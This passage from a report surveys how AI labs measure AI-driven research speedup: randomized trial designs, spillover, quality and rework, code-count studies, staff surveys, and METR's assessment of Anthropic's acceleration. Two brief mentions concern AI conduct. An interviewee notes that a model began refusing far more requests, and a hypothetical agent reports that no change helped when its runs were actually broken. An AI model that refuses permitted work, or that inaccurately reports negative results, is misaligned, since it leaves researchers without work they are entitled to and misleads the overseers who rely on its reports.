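| People in teams where nobody has AI | 10 |
| People without AI in mixed teams | 7.7 |
| People with AI in mixed teams | 5 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the spillover, 1.3x. Dividing the second by the third gives 1.54x, which an ordinary trial within teams would have measured. Multiplying the two gives the full 2x.

The spillover estimate compares teams, so it is as imprecise as other comparisons between teams. Suppose the lab has 100 people in 20 teams, and people's average log times have a standard deviation of 0.4. Half of the teams are mixed, and half of the people in each mixed team have AI. With r = 0.2 as before, the estimate of 1.3x would have an interval of roughly 1.0x to 1.6x. The lab would learn that spillover probably exists, but little about its size. The design also misses any spillover that reaches the teams without AI,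 such as a longer queue for chips.

A lab can also check for spillover using data it already has. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), an observational study of researchers' output, left out comparison authors who had been connected to future AI users before those users started, because they might have picked up AI methods from these collaborators. The estimated productivity gains were 20% for 2023, 47% for 2024 and 81% for 2025. Leaving out authors connected to an AI user at any time raised the estimates to 25%, 51% and 88%. One would expect this increase if spillover shrinks the estimate, but authors without such connections may differ in other ways, and according to the study, the exercise does not bound the size of any spillover.

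A lab could do the same with its code-review records by excluding untreated engineers who handled many AI-written changes. It should report this alongside the main result, never in place of it, because excluding people based on what happened after randomization can introduce a new bias. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty so that researchers could exclude their data. Those exclusions can introduce the same kind of bias, so the admissions are more useful for estimating how much AI use differed between the arms.

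### How long a trial should last

Longer trials capture more of the work but give spillover more time to build up. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and clean identification of cause and effect.

People need time to learn a tool and time for the excitement to wear off. Dillon and colleagues found that weekly use of the office assistant peaked at 55% of workers when they first got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months. By contrast, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that customer-service staff at Alibaba accepted the AI's suggestions in full more and more often as the trial went on. A two-week trial would have overstated lasting use in the first case and understated it in the second.

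Even large trials have trouble measuring learning. Cui and colleagues compared developers' first three months on Copilot with later months, and a simple before-and-after analysis suggested that the gain grew from 2% to 11%. The estimates based on random assignment were about 32% for both periods, but their standard errors of about 18 and 22 points made them too imprecise to show whether the gain grew.

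The choice of weeks can matter a lot in a trial. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes one engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco who worked with four AI agents for three periods of three weeks. Output per hour, measured in the bank's own complexity points, rose 5.4-fold between the first period and the third. Much of the first period went to setup, which earned few points, and later work shifted toward user-interface tasks, which the scoring system rates higher. The case had no comparison group, so it gives no estimate of AI's effect, but a three-week trial would have given a very different impression from a nine-week one. The time from starting work to delivering it stayed at 15 to 20 days throughout, because it depended on sign-offs and handovers.

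Training runs impose a similar floor. Suppose an experiment needs two weeks of engineering followed by a three-week run. If AI doubles the engineering speed, the experiment takes four weeks instead of five, a 1.25x speedup in clock time. A trial that ends before the run does would measure only the 2x engineering speedup. Engineers can work on something else during the run, so their output may rise by more than 1.25x, but the experiment will still take four weeks.

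Projects that last months are the hardest to include. A project that takes ten weeks without AI and six with it would be finished only in the AI arm of an eight-week trial. As with abandoned tasks, the lab can record unfinished projects as taking "at least eight weeks", or it can agree on milestones beforehand, such as the first complete training run, and time those.

Unplanned events can also disrupt long trials. Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot trial, begun in April 2023, after layoffs removed 42% of the developers in it. From the incomplete data, Cui and colleagues estimated a 39% fall in completed tasks, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial would lower their combined estimate of the gain from 26% to 21%.

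In a lab, the most predictable interruption is a new model. A six-month trial that started with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would still have been running when Fable 5 arrived. Models can also change without notice. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that the same model had begun refusing far more requests than when the team designed its experiment. A lab can keep one version of its own model fixed, but then it has to keep engineers from using a better one. Alternatively, it can let the AI arm always use the newest tools. The comparison remains valid as long as everyone in that arm gets each update at the same time, but the result is an average over several models and doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

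### Matching the design to the time available

| Time available | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Days | The same task for everyone, or a coin flip for each task | Misses learning and long jobs |
| Weeks | Switching teams between conditions, or staggered access to a new model | Carryover, and spillover between teams |
| Months | Whole teams in fixed conditions, with a two-stage design if there are enough teams | Few teams, refusals and model changes |

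Trials of a few days, such as METR's eight-hour pilot, leave little time for spillover, and people will accept working without AI for that long. Only trials lasting months cover whole research projects, but they need dozens of teams, and few labs could keep half of those teams on old tools throughout.

For a lab with about 100 willing engineers, staggered access over six to eight weeks looks like the best of the longer designs. It fits how companies already release tools, and nobody has to give up AI. Because this design measures only the gain over the previous model, the lab would still need a short AI-free trial to estimate the speedup over unaided work.

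## Counting quality as well as speed

Every design so far compares how long work takes. But a task that finishes sooner can be worth less, because the result is worse or the task mattered less. Suppose an engineer with AI writes an evaluation script before lunch, and a colleague spends the afternoon finding out that it marks correct answers wrong whenever they end in a full stop. The engineer's time log shows half a day saved but doesn't include the colleague's afternoon. To know what AI adds to its research, a lab needs to measure quality-adjusted output, which accounts for errors, rework, review time and usefulness.

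### Time to an accepted result

The simplest adjustment is to keep the clock running until somebody accepts the work. Suppose a task takes eight hours unaided and four with AI, which looks like a speedup of 2x. The AI version takes a reviewer half an hour longer to check. One time in four, the reviewer finds it so flawed that the engineer has to do the whole job again by hand, which takes the usual eight hours. The expected time with AI is then

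4 + 0.5 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.5 hours

and the speedup is 8 ÷ 6.5, or 1.23x. If the chance of redoing the work rose to 44%, there would be no speedup at all.

The result depends on how people repair bad work, and on how often unaided work fails too.

| Assumption | Hours unaided | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra review or rework | 8 | 4 | 2x |
| Half an hour of extra review | 8 | 4.5 | 1.78x |
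| Extra review, 25% redone by hand | 8 | 6.5 | 1.23x |
| Extra review, 25% redone with AI until it passes | 8 | 6 | 1.33x |
| As in the third row, but 10% of work done by hand also needs redoing | 8.8 | 6.7 | 1.31x |

The last row is a reminder to count rework in both arms. Engineers also make mistakes without AI, so a trial that looks for faults only in AI-assisted work will understate the speedup.

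Rework also affects the choice of average. In the third row, three quarters of the AI tasks take 4.5 hours and the rest take 12.5. The ratio of total hours gives a speedup of 1.23x. Averaging the logarithms of task times, as METR did in its first trial, gives 1.38x because it gives less weight to the 12.5-hour tasks. The ratio of total hours is the better headline figure here because it fully counts the time spent on those tasks.

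### Checking the work

Reviewers should not know which arm the work came from. Those who distrust AI may reject code they would have accepted from a colleague, and enthusiasts may accept it too easily. The lab can remove tool names from the change descriptions, run all the code through the same formatter and pick reviewers from another team. Reviewers will still recognise some AI code by its style, so the lab can ask them to guess the arm after each verdict, then check how often they are right and whether they are harsher on work they believe came from AI.

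The lab also has to write down the acceptance standard before anyone starts, since reviewers can become less strict when they are busy. For a change to training code, the standard might be that the tests pass, that the loss matches a reference run within an agreed margin for the first thousand steps, and that a colleague can launch the job from the written instructions. If the first submission fails, the engineer keeps working and the extra time counts toward the total.

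Some faults appear only after acceptance. The lab can choose a period, such as eight weeks, and add to each task's total all the hours that anyone spends repairing or reverting the work in that period. Ordinary records would list those hours under whoever does the repair, who may be in the other arm. Reverts are easy to count but miss many faults. For example, a data loader that silently repeats a few examples might make a model slightly worse for months without anyone reverting it.

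These measures need exact definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a merged pull request as human-reviewed if a person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. It measures review comments per thousand lines, counting at most 20 per reviewer on each pull request so that one long argument can't dominate. The weighting also matters. Among 332 active code repositories, pooled review rates were 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI work than for other work, but the gap was no longer consistent when the analysis weighted by contributor.

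For research results, the closest equivalent of a defect check is replication, in which a second person reruns the experiment from the code and notes with a different random seed. Replication matters more when AI makes experiments easier to run. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas, 10 of which really work, with an experiment that detects 80% of real improvements and gives a false positive for 5% of useless ideas. On average, the team finds 8 real improvements and 4.5 false ones. With AI, the team also tests 200 long shots, of which only 4 work, and this adds 3.2 real improvements and 9.8 false ones. Real improvements rise by only 40%, but reported improvements double, from 12.5 to 25.5, so a trial that counted reported improvements would show a 2x gain from AI.

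Replicating every result would use too many chips, so a lab would have to rerun a random sample from each arm. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 10% to 25%, the lab would need to check about 100 results per arm.

### Passing the code to someone else

An acceptance test shows that code works, but not how easy it will be to change later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI use affects later changes to code, in a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

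People who had inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who had inherited handwritten code. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the data are compatible with a sizeable benefit, no effect or some harm. The two groups' final code also did not differ significantly on an automated maintainability score.

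That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but got 75, so they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about two thirds of a standard deviation. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, which made their automatic timings useless, so the analysis relies on 67 time estimates that people gave afterwards from memory.

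The design also can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who used it and those who didn't. Borg and colleagues randomized who inherited which code, but mostly let people in the first phase work with or without AI as they preferred. The AI group included more Java beginners, and the statistical model can adjust for that only to the extent that people rated their own skill accurately. Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so the comparison leaves out the worst code from both groups.

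Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody in the other group added more than 660. Adding one feature to a small application may not reveal the problems caused by so much extra code, which could grow with each later change. The first phase also took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used autocomplete and chat tools. Agents now write much larger pieces of code that their users may never read closely.

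A lab could repeat the experiment on its own code, randomly assigning who uses AI in the first phase as well. It would have to decide whether the second engineer may use AI. A ban, which Borg and colleagues imposed, lets the lab measure how well a person can understand the inherited code. Allowing AI is closer to normal practice, and AI may be good at cleaning up code that AI wrote.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

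Even if all the work meets the same standard, hours saved can exaggerate the gain because people choose different tasks once they have AI. In May 2026, METR distinguished three kinds of uplift that can be used to calculate the size of this exaggeration. The first two are uplift on old tasks, which people chose before they had AI, and uplift on new tasks, which they choose with it. Each is the hours those tasks take without AI divided by the hours they take with AI. The third, uplift in value, is how much more a day's work is worth with AI.

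In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, and so finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

| Workload | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 | 6 | 1.33x |
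| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 | 8 | 1.5x |

The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for the documents nobody wrote. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, which is METR's assumption, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x. That lies between the other two figures, as METR expects in general:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

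This is because the engineer could have chosen differently. With AI, the old day's work takes only six hours, so the engineer could have done 1.33 times as much of it in eight. They chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least 1.33 times the old day's work to them. Without AI, the new mix would have taken 12 hours, so they could have done two thirds of it in eight. They did the old mix instead, so two thirds of the new day's work can't be worth more than all of the old day's, and the uplift in value is at most 1.5x.

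This argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know how much time AI saves them and choose the most valuable mix of work. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ordering under these conditions in *Formal Uplift*. Real engineers may not meet them. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and METR notes that misjudgements like this could reverse the ordering.

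The gap between the two bounds widens quickly as AI improves. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, METR's formula gives a speedup of 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks.

The gap between uplift on new tasks and uplift in value is widest for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick, which Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks". For these tasks, the first can exceed the second by any factor. One of the two researchers started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would once have taken months, so the measured speedup is very large. But he had built almost none before, which is evidence that they were never worth much to him compared with the effort.

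A task-level trial in which engineers list the work they currently want to do mostly measures uplift on new tasks, excluding any tasks they hold back. A lab can also get the lower bound by running a fixed-task trial on two sets of jobs, one from its 2024 records and one from last quarter's. It should calculate the ratio of total hours for each set, because the ordering applies to totals and not to averages of logarithms. If the speedup is 1.3x on the old jobs and 3x on the recent ones, the lab can't claim that AI has tripled what its engineers achieve, but it also can't rule out a gain well over 1.3x. To narrow the range, someone has to judge what the work was worth. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", which leaves the judgement to the people being measured. A lab could instead ask managers who don't know which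 tasks involved AI to rank the finished work.

### More code, less extra output

If AI shifts people toward tasks that take little effort, or moves their effort from writing code to checking it, the amount of code should grow faster than the number of finished products. Several large studies in 2026 found this pattern, though none randomized access to AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, since many of the adopter's contemporaries were probably using AI privately. They compared how the two developers' activity changed. The effects of adopting AI shrink steadily from raw code to finished software.

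| Measure | Developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent, relative to matched controls |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Lines of code would suggest that AI had made these developers 17 times as productive. Releases suggest 1.3 times. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review. How far one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. For a single stage with equal weights, the model gives

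Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the work arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort and Y is the stage's output, all set to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). If AI doubles X and people put in the same effort, Y rises to only 1.21. If AI multiplies X by ten, Y is 1.26, and no amount of extra code can push it any higher. The equal weights are only for illustration, but a low elasticity always produces a ceiling of this kind.

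People may adopt a coding agent when they have a lot to build, which would make its effect look larger than it is. Demirer and colleagues found no similar effect when they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, which makes this less worrying. Their evidence on quality is limited because it comes from ratings and downloads in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. The study also covers little internal software, which is most of what a lab's engineers write.

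*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms using records from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare each firm's change after adoption with changes at firms that adopted later or never. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of issues resolved, meaning pieces of work that reached users, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that issues had become larger, which would have hidden a gain.

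They attribute this to a bottleneck in code review. With agents, reviews took longer, attracted more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Some of the extra review may have caught real faults, so a lab that cut review to speed things up could lose quality that these figures don't show. Adoption is measured for whole firms, so the estimates also average in engineers who barely used the tools.

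To get past that bottleneck, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and found that monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09x. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the firm. To isolate the effect of AI, the paper compares each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Its main estimate is 1.46x at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect of adoption at 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither is statistically distinguishable from no effect at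 the 5% level. He, Agarwal and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The obvious quality measures held up fairly well. The share of pull requests that merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. But the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers came to cover 84%. The standard for merging may therefore have dropped, which makes the merge rate weaker evidence of quality. Reverts per developer also rose 1.4x, and their share fell partly because all pull requests rose 1.8x.

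He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they don't claim that it stayed the same. They had no data on incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Their checks make it unlikely that engineers met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Still, the target was a count of merged code, and Anthropic also uses merged code when it reports the share that Claude wrote.

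### When the answer is no

These studies measure software that people ship, but a research team also produces answers. An engineer who spends two days showing that a promising change to the optimiser doesn't help may have saved the team three weeks. The code for that test usually stays on an unmerged branch. It would count as a failure in He and colleagues' merge rate, Demirer and colleagues would find no release, and Chen and Stratton would find no deployed work. All three measures could therefore miss a gain if AI helps researchers abandon bad ideas sooner, or a loss if AI leads them to abandon good ideas because of a faulty test.

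A negative result is valuable only if it is right, and a broken experiment often produces what looks like a negative result. Suppose an agent tests ten changes overnight and reports that none helped. It may have misspelled a setting, so that the changes never took effect and every run matched the baseline. The team can guard against this with a positive control, which is one extra run with a change already known to help. If that run doesn't show the known gain, the setup's negative results can't be trusted.

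A trial can give credit for negative results by measuring the time to answer a question instead of the time to find an improvement. Before the task is randomly assigned to an arm, the researcher writes down the question and what evidence would settle it either way, including the smallest gain worth finding. Timing stops when a reviewer who doesn't know which arm the task was in agrees that the evidence settles the question, whatever the answer. Reviewers should require a positive control in both arms. The sample of results chosen for replication should include negative ones, because people seldom recheck an idea that they believe has failed.

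## Surveys, code counts and outside assessments

Labs mostly estimate their own speedup without running a trial, by polling staff, counting code, or tracking how fast their models' benchmark scores are rising. In 2026 Anthropic also let an outside team study its internal data. These methods are cheaper than a trial, and nobody has to work without AI. For Anthropic alone, they produced figures in 2026 that ranged from 1.5x to 12x.

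It is unclear whether any lab has run a randomized trial on its own AI researchers. The closest published example is Google's 2024 trial, but its participants were software engineers building a logging service. METR listed the kinds of evidence it saw at Anthropic up to October 29, 2026. The public list, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes staff surveys, counts of code and pull requests, and interviews, but no randomized trial. Anthropic redacted the detailed version, so the public list doesn't rule one out.

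| 2026 | Evidence from Anthropic | What it describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Staff survey | Median self-reported gain in output | 4x |
| April | Mythos Preview system card | Overall pace of AI progress | "well short" of 2x |
| April to June | Merged code per contributor | Amount per day, relative to 2021–2024 | 8x |
| August | Public risk report | Overall pace of AI progress | less than 2x |
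| September | Opus 5.5 system card | Speed of AI research | at least 1.5x |
| October | Slack polls | Average self-reported productivity gain with the best internal model | about 12x |
| October | METR's assessment | Growth in benchmark scores, relative to the rate before October 2025 | 1.9x |

Some of the spread in the results comes from measuring different things, since a person's output can rise much faster than a company's progress. The rest is error, and most of these methods can't estimate its size.

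### Asking the staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

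A single answer can noticeably change the result of a small survey. Suppose a lab asks 20 engineers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. If the lab counts the blank as a no, the share of all its engineers who would say yes could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If the blank meant yes, that limit rises to 22%. A yes-or-no question about replacement also can't distinguish small speedups from large ones, because people would answer no whether AI made them 1.1 or 3 times as fast. METR similarly objected that Anthropic's overall argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

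METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It recommended a bigger sample, different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning.

Asking for a number gives finer answers, but they are hard to interpret. According to a forum post by wunan, an earlier Anthropic system card reported a median self-reported uplift of 2x among power users and a mean above 3x, so a minority must have given much higher answers. By March 2026 the median in Anthropic's survey was 4x. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated their own uplift at about 12x on average, double what they had reported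 for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the March figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic is as well off now as it would be if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely. Someone filling in a poll may be thinking only of coding, or of tasks they would never have attempted by hand, and 4x could be an honest answer in either case.

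OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents, and the median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. The answers are harder to misread because researchers had to state a sacrifice. If a team with agents and 60% of its people produces as much as the full team without agents, each remaining person does the work of 1.67 people without agents.

Converting the computing-power answer requires an assumption about how much research depends on chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested roughly

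research speedup = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the speedup of the researchers' own work and C is the change in computing power. Agents make up for a cut to 70% of the chips when L^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, which gives L = 1.34x. Under the same formula, researchers whose work really went 4 times as fast should be willing to give up 82% of their chips. The comparison is loose, since the trades were hypothetical and the 4x comes from a different company. Still, answers of 1.3x to 1.7x and of 4x, from staff at two companies with similar tools, suggest that the wording of the question matters a great deal.

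A METR survey in May 2026 asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers were between 1.4x and 2x. Asking about value avoids counting extra low-value tasks at full weight, but the respondents held a much wider range of jobs than a lab's research staff does.

### Counting merged code

Code counts don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that this implies Anthropic's researchers got more than twice as much done. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

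In his model, a researcher divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else, and AI speeds up only the coding. The gain in total output is

U = [b·g^(s−1) + (1−b)]^(1/(s−1))

The symbols mean the following:

- U is the researcher uplift, meaning total research output with AI divided by output without it.
- b is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI.
- g is the coding speedup, meaning how much more code the researcher produces per hour of coding.
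- s is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, such as planning experiments.

When s is close to 0, more code is useless without more of the other work, and more of the other work is useless without more code. When s is well above 1, either can largely replace the other. The formula is undefined at s = 1 but approaches g^b as s approaches 1.

If b is 0.5, the share Kwa uses, and g is 8, then at s = 0.5, g^(s−1) is 8^(−0.5), or 0.354. Half of 0.354, plus 0.5, is 0.677, and raising that to the power −2 gives an uplift of 2.18x. The uplift falls to 1.78x as s approaches 0 and rises to 2.83x as s approaches 1.

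However, Anthropic's eightfold figure is for total code output, which Kwa calls M, and not for code per hour. The two differ because researchers change how much time they spend on coding once it gets faster. If they allocate their time to get the most value, then

M = g^s ÷ U^(s−1)

The table compares the results of fixing the hourly speedup at 8 with those of fixing total code output at 8.

| s | Uplift if g = 8 | Code output if g = 8 | Hourly speedup needed for M = 8 | Uplift if M = 8 |
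|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.78x | 1.8x | impossible | none |
| 0.5 | 2.18x | 4.2x | 23x | 2.75x |
| close to 1 | 2.83x | 8x | 8x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.5x | 14.2x | 4.8x | 2.91x |

The last column hardly changes with s. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers move time away from coding, so merging eight times as much code takes a very large hourly speedup, which frees many hours for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel when M is near 7.4 (e²), as it is here. So a lab that doesn't know s can learn more from total code output than from coding speed.

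Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out low values of s. At s = 0.3, researchers would need a 114-fold hourly speedup and would now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausible. This step assumes that researchers use their time sensibly, but the same figure could come from a low s and a lot of code that hardly anyone needs. The GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied wrote 17 times as many lines after adopting every kind of AI tool, but made only 1.3 times as many releases. Kwa's formula at s = 1 would give those developers an uplift of about 4x. Releases are a crude measure of finished work and GitHub projects are not AI research, but the example shows that code output can grow far more than finished work.

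Kwa adjusts his estimate for some of these problems. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, such as the core of a training system, than with throwaway scripts. When he assumes that the logarithm of the speedup on high-stakes code is a third as large, the uplift drops to 2.33x to 2.66x. AI also writes longer code for the same job. Among the ten developers in METR's first trial who had tasks in both arms, AI-allowed tasks added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines as AI-disallowed tasks (95% interval). Dividing the eightfold figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4x, and his model then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

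He doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models would have to be far wordier than older ones to explain that rise. He concedes that people who code very fast may stop reading what they produce, which could make the code more bloated.

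Cadillac tasks, the work people take on only because AI makes it quick, also inflate the count. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. He argues that such code must have some value, because if AI does a job 25 times as fast and a sensible person chooses to do it, the result is worth at least a twenty-fifth of what they would have produced by hand in the time the job would have taken without AI. This minimum doesn't hold if people code because they enjoy it.

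His colleague Nate Rush, whose comment Kwa quotes, agrees that a 2x uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x than 8x. Kwa's formula at s = 1 would then give an uplift of about 1.6x. Kwa's central estimate of uplift is 2.5x, so the two mainly disagree about how much of the new code matters, which Anthropic could investigate with its own records.

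Averaging across people can also overstate the uplift. The eightfold figure is a mean over everyone who merged code in the previous twelve months. Suppose nine contributors out of ten double their output and the tenth, who runs dozens of agents, merges 62 times as much. The mean increase is 8x, which Kwa's formula converts to an uplift of 2.83x. Applying the formula to each person and then averaging gives 2.06x, because a very large increase in one person's code adds less to the average uplift than the same amount of code spread over the group. Anthropic could help readers check for this skew by publishing the median alongside the mean.

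An uplift above 2x would not contradict Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers work 2.83 times as fast and computing power stays constant, research speeds up by only 1.77x. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5x.

### An outside team with inside access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the project's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's effort at about two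 and a half full-time people.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5x to 2.8x). The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7x, and Infobae attributes the difference to new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

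The interval covers chance variation in the scores, but the estimate also depends on the choice of analysis. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, according to Bot Mutiny, and the estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. The estimate for Anthropic's models alone may have been higher because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, or because its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks.

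In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how the philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4x, by a different route. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. In the invented example, a 5-point jump would leave 14 points of steady yearly growth, or 1.4x. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR's conclusion rests mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. If so, outsiders can reanalyse only the evidence that METR relied on less.

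Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought they were the right trade-off. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The assessment is therefore more independent than a lab's own report, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

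Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR thought other non-AI causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives an AI-attributable speedup of about 1.7x. The 80% estimate is based on judgement, interviews and timing, with no comparison group. The timing evidence is that the faster trend began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

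METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the real-world effect of better models.

Anthropic's published statements were more cautious. Its August risk report said progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97x from the private report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*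 (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July 15. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

In September Anthropic still did not claim a sustained doubling, and its Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. That is compatible with METR's estimate of 1.9x, whose interval starts at 1.5x and includes 2x. In November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but partly on the basis of forecasts for future models, so the declaration doesn't show whether the September estimate was too low.

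### Checking these figures with a small trial

Indirect evidence and recent trials both indicate that AI now probably speeds up technical work, but the trials found smaller effects. In METR's second trial, the speedup was 1.22x for returning developers and 1.04x for new recruits. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think these estimates are too low. In the last quarter of 2025, while that trial was running, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the baseline, which Kwa's formula converts to a 1.6x speedup. That is at the upper edge of the interval for returning developers (0.92x to 1.61x) and well above the interval for new recruits. Anthropic's staff may gain more from AI because they use the newest models before anyone else, but no trial has compared them with open-source developers.

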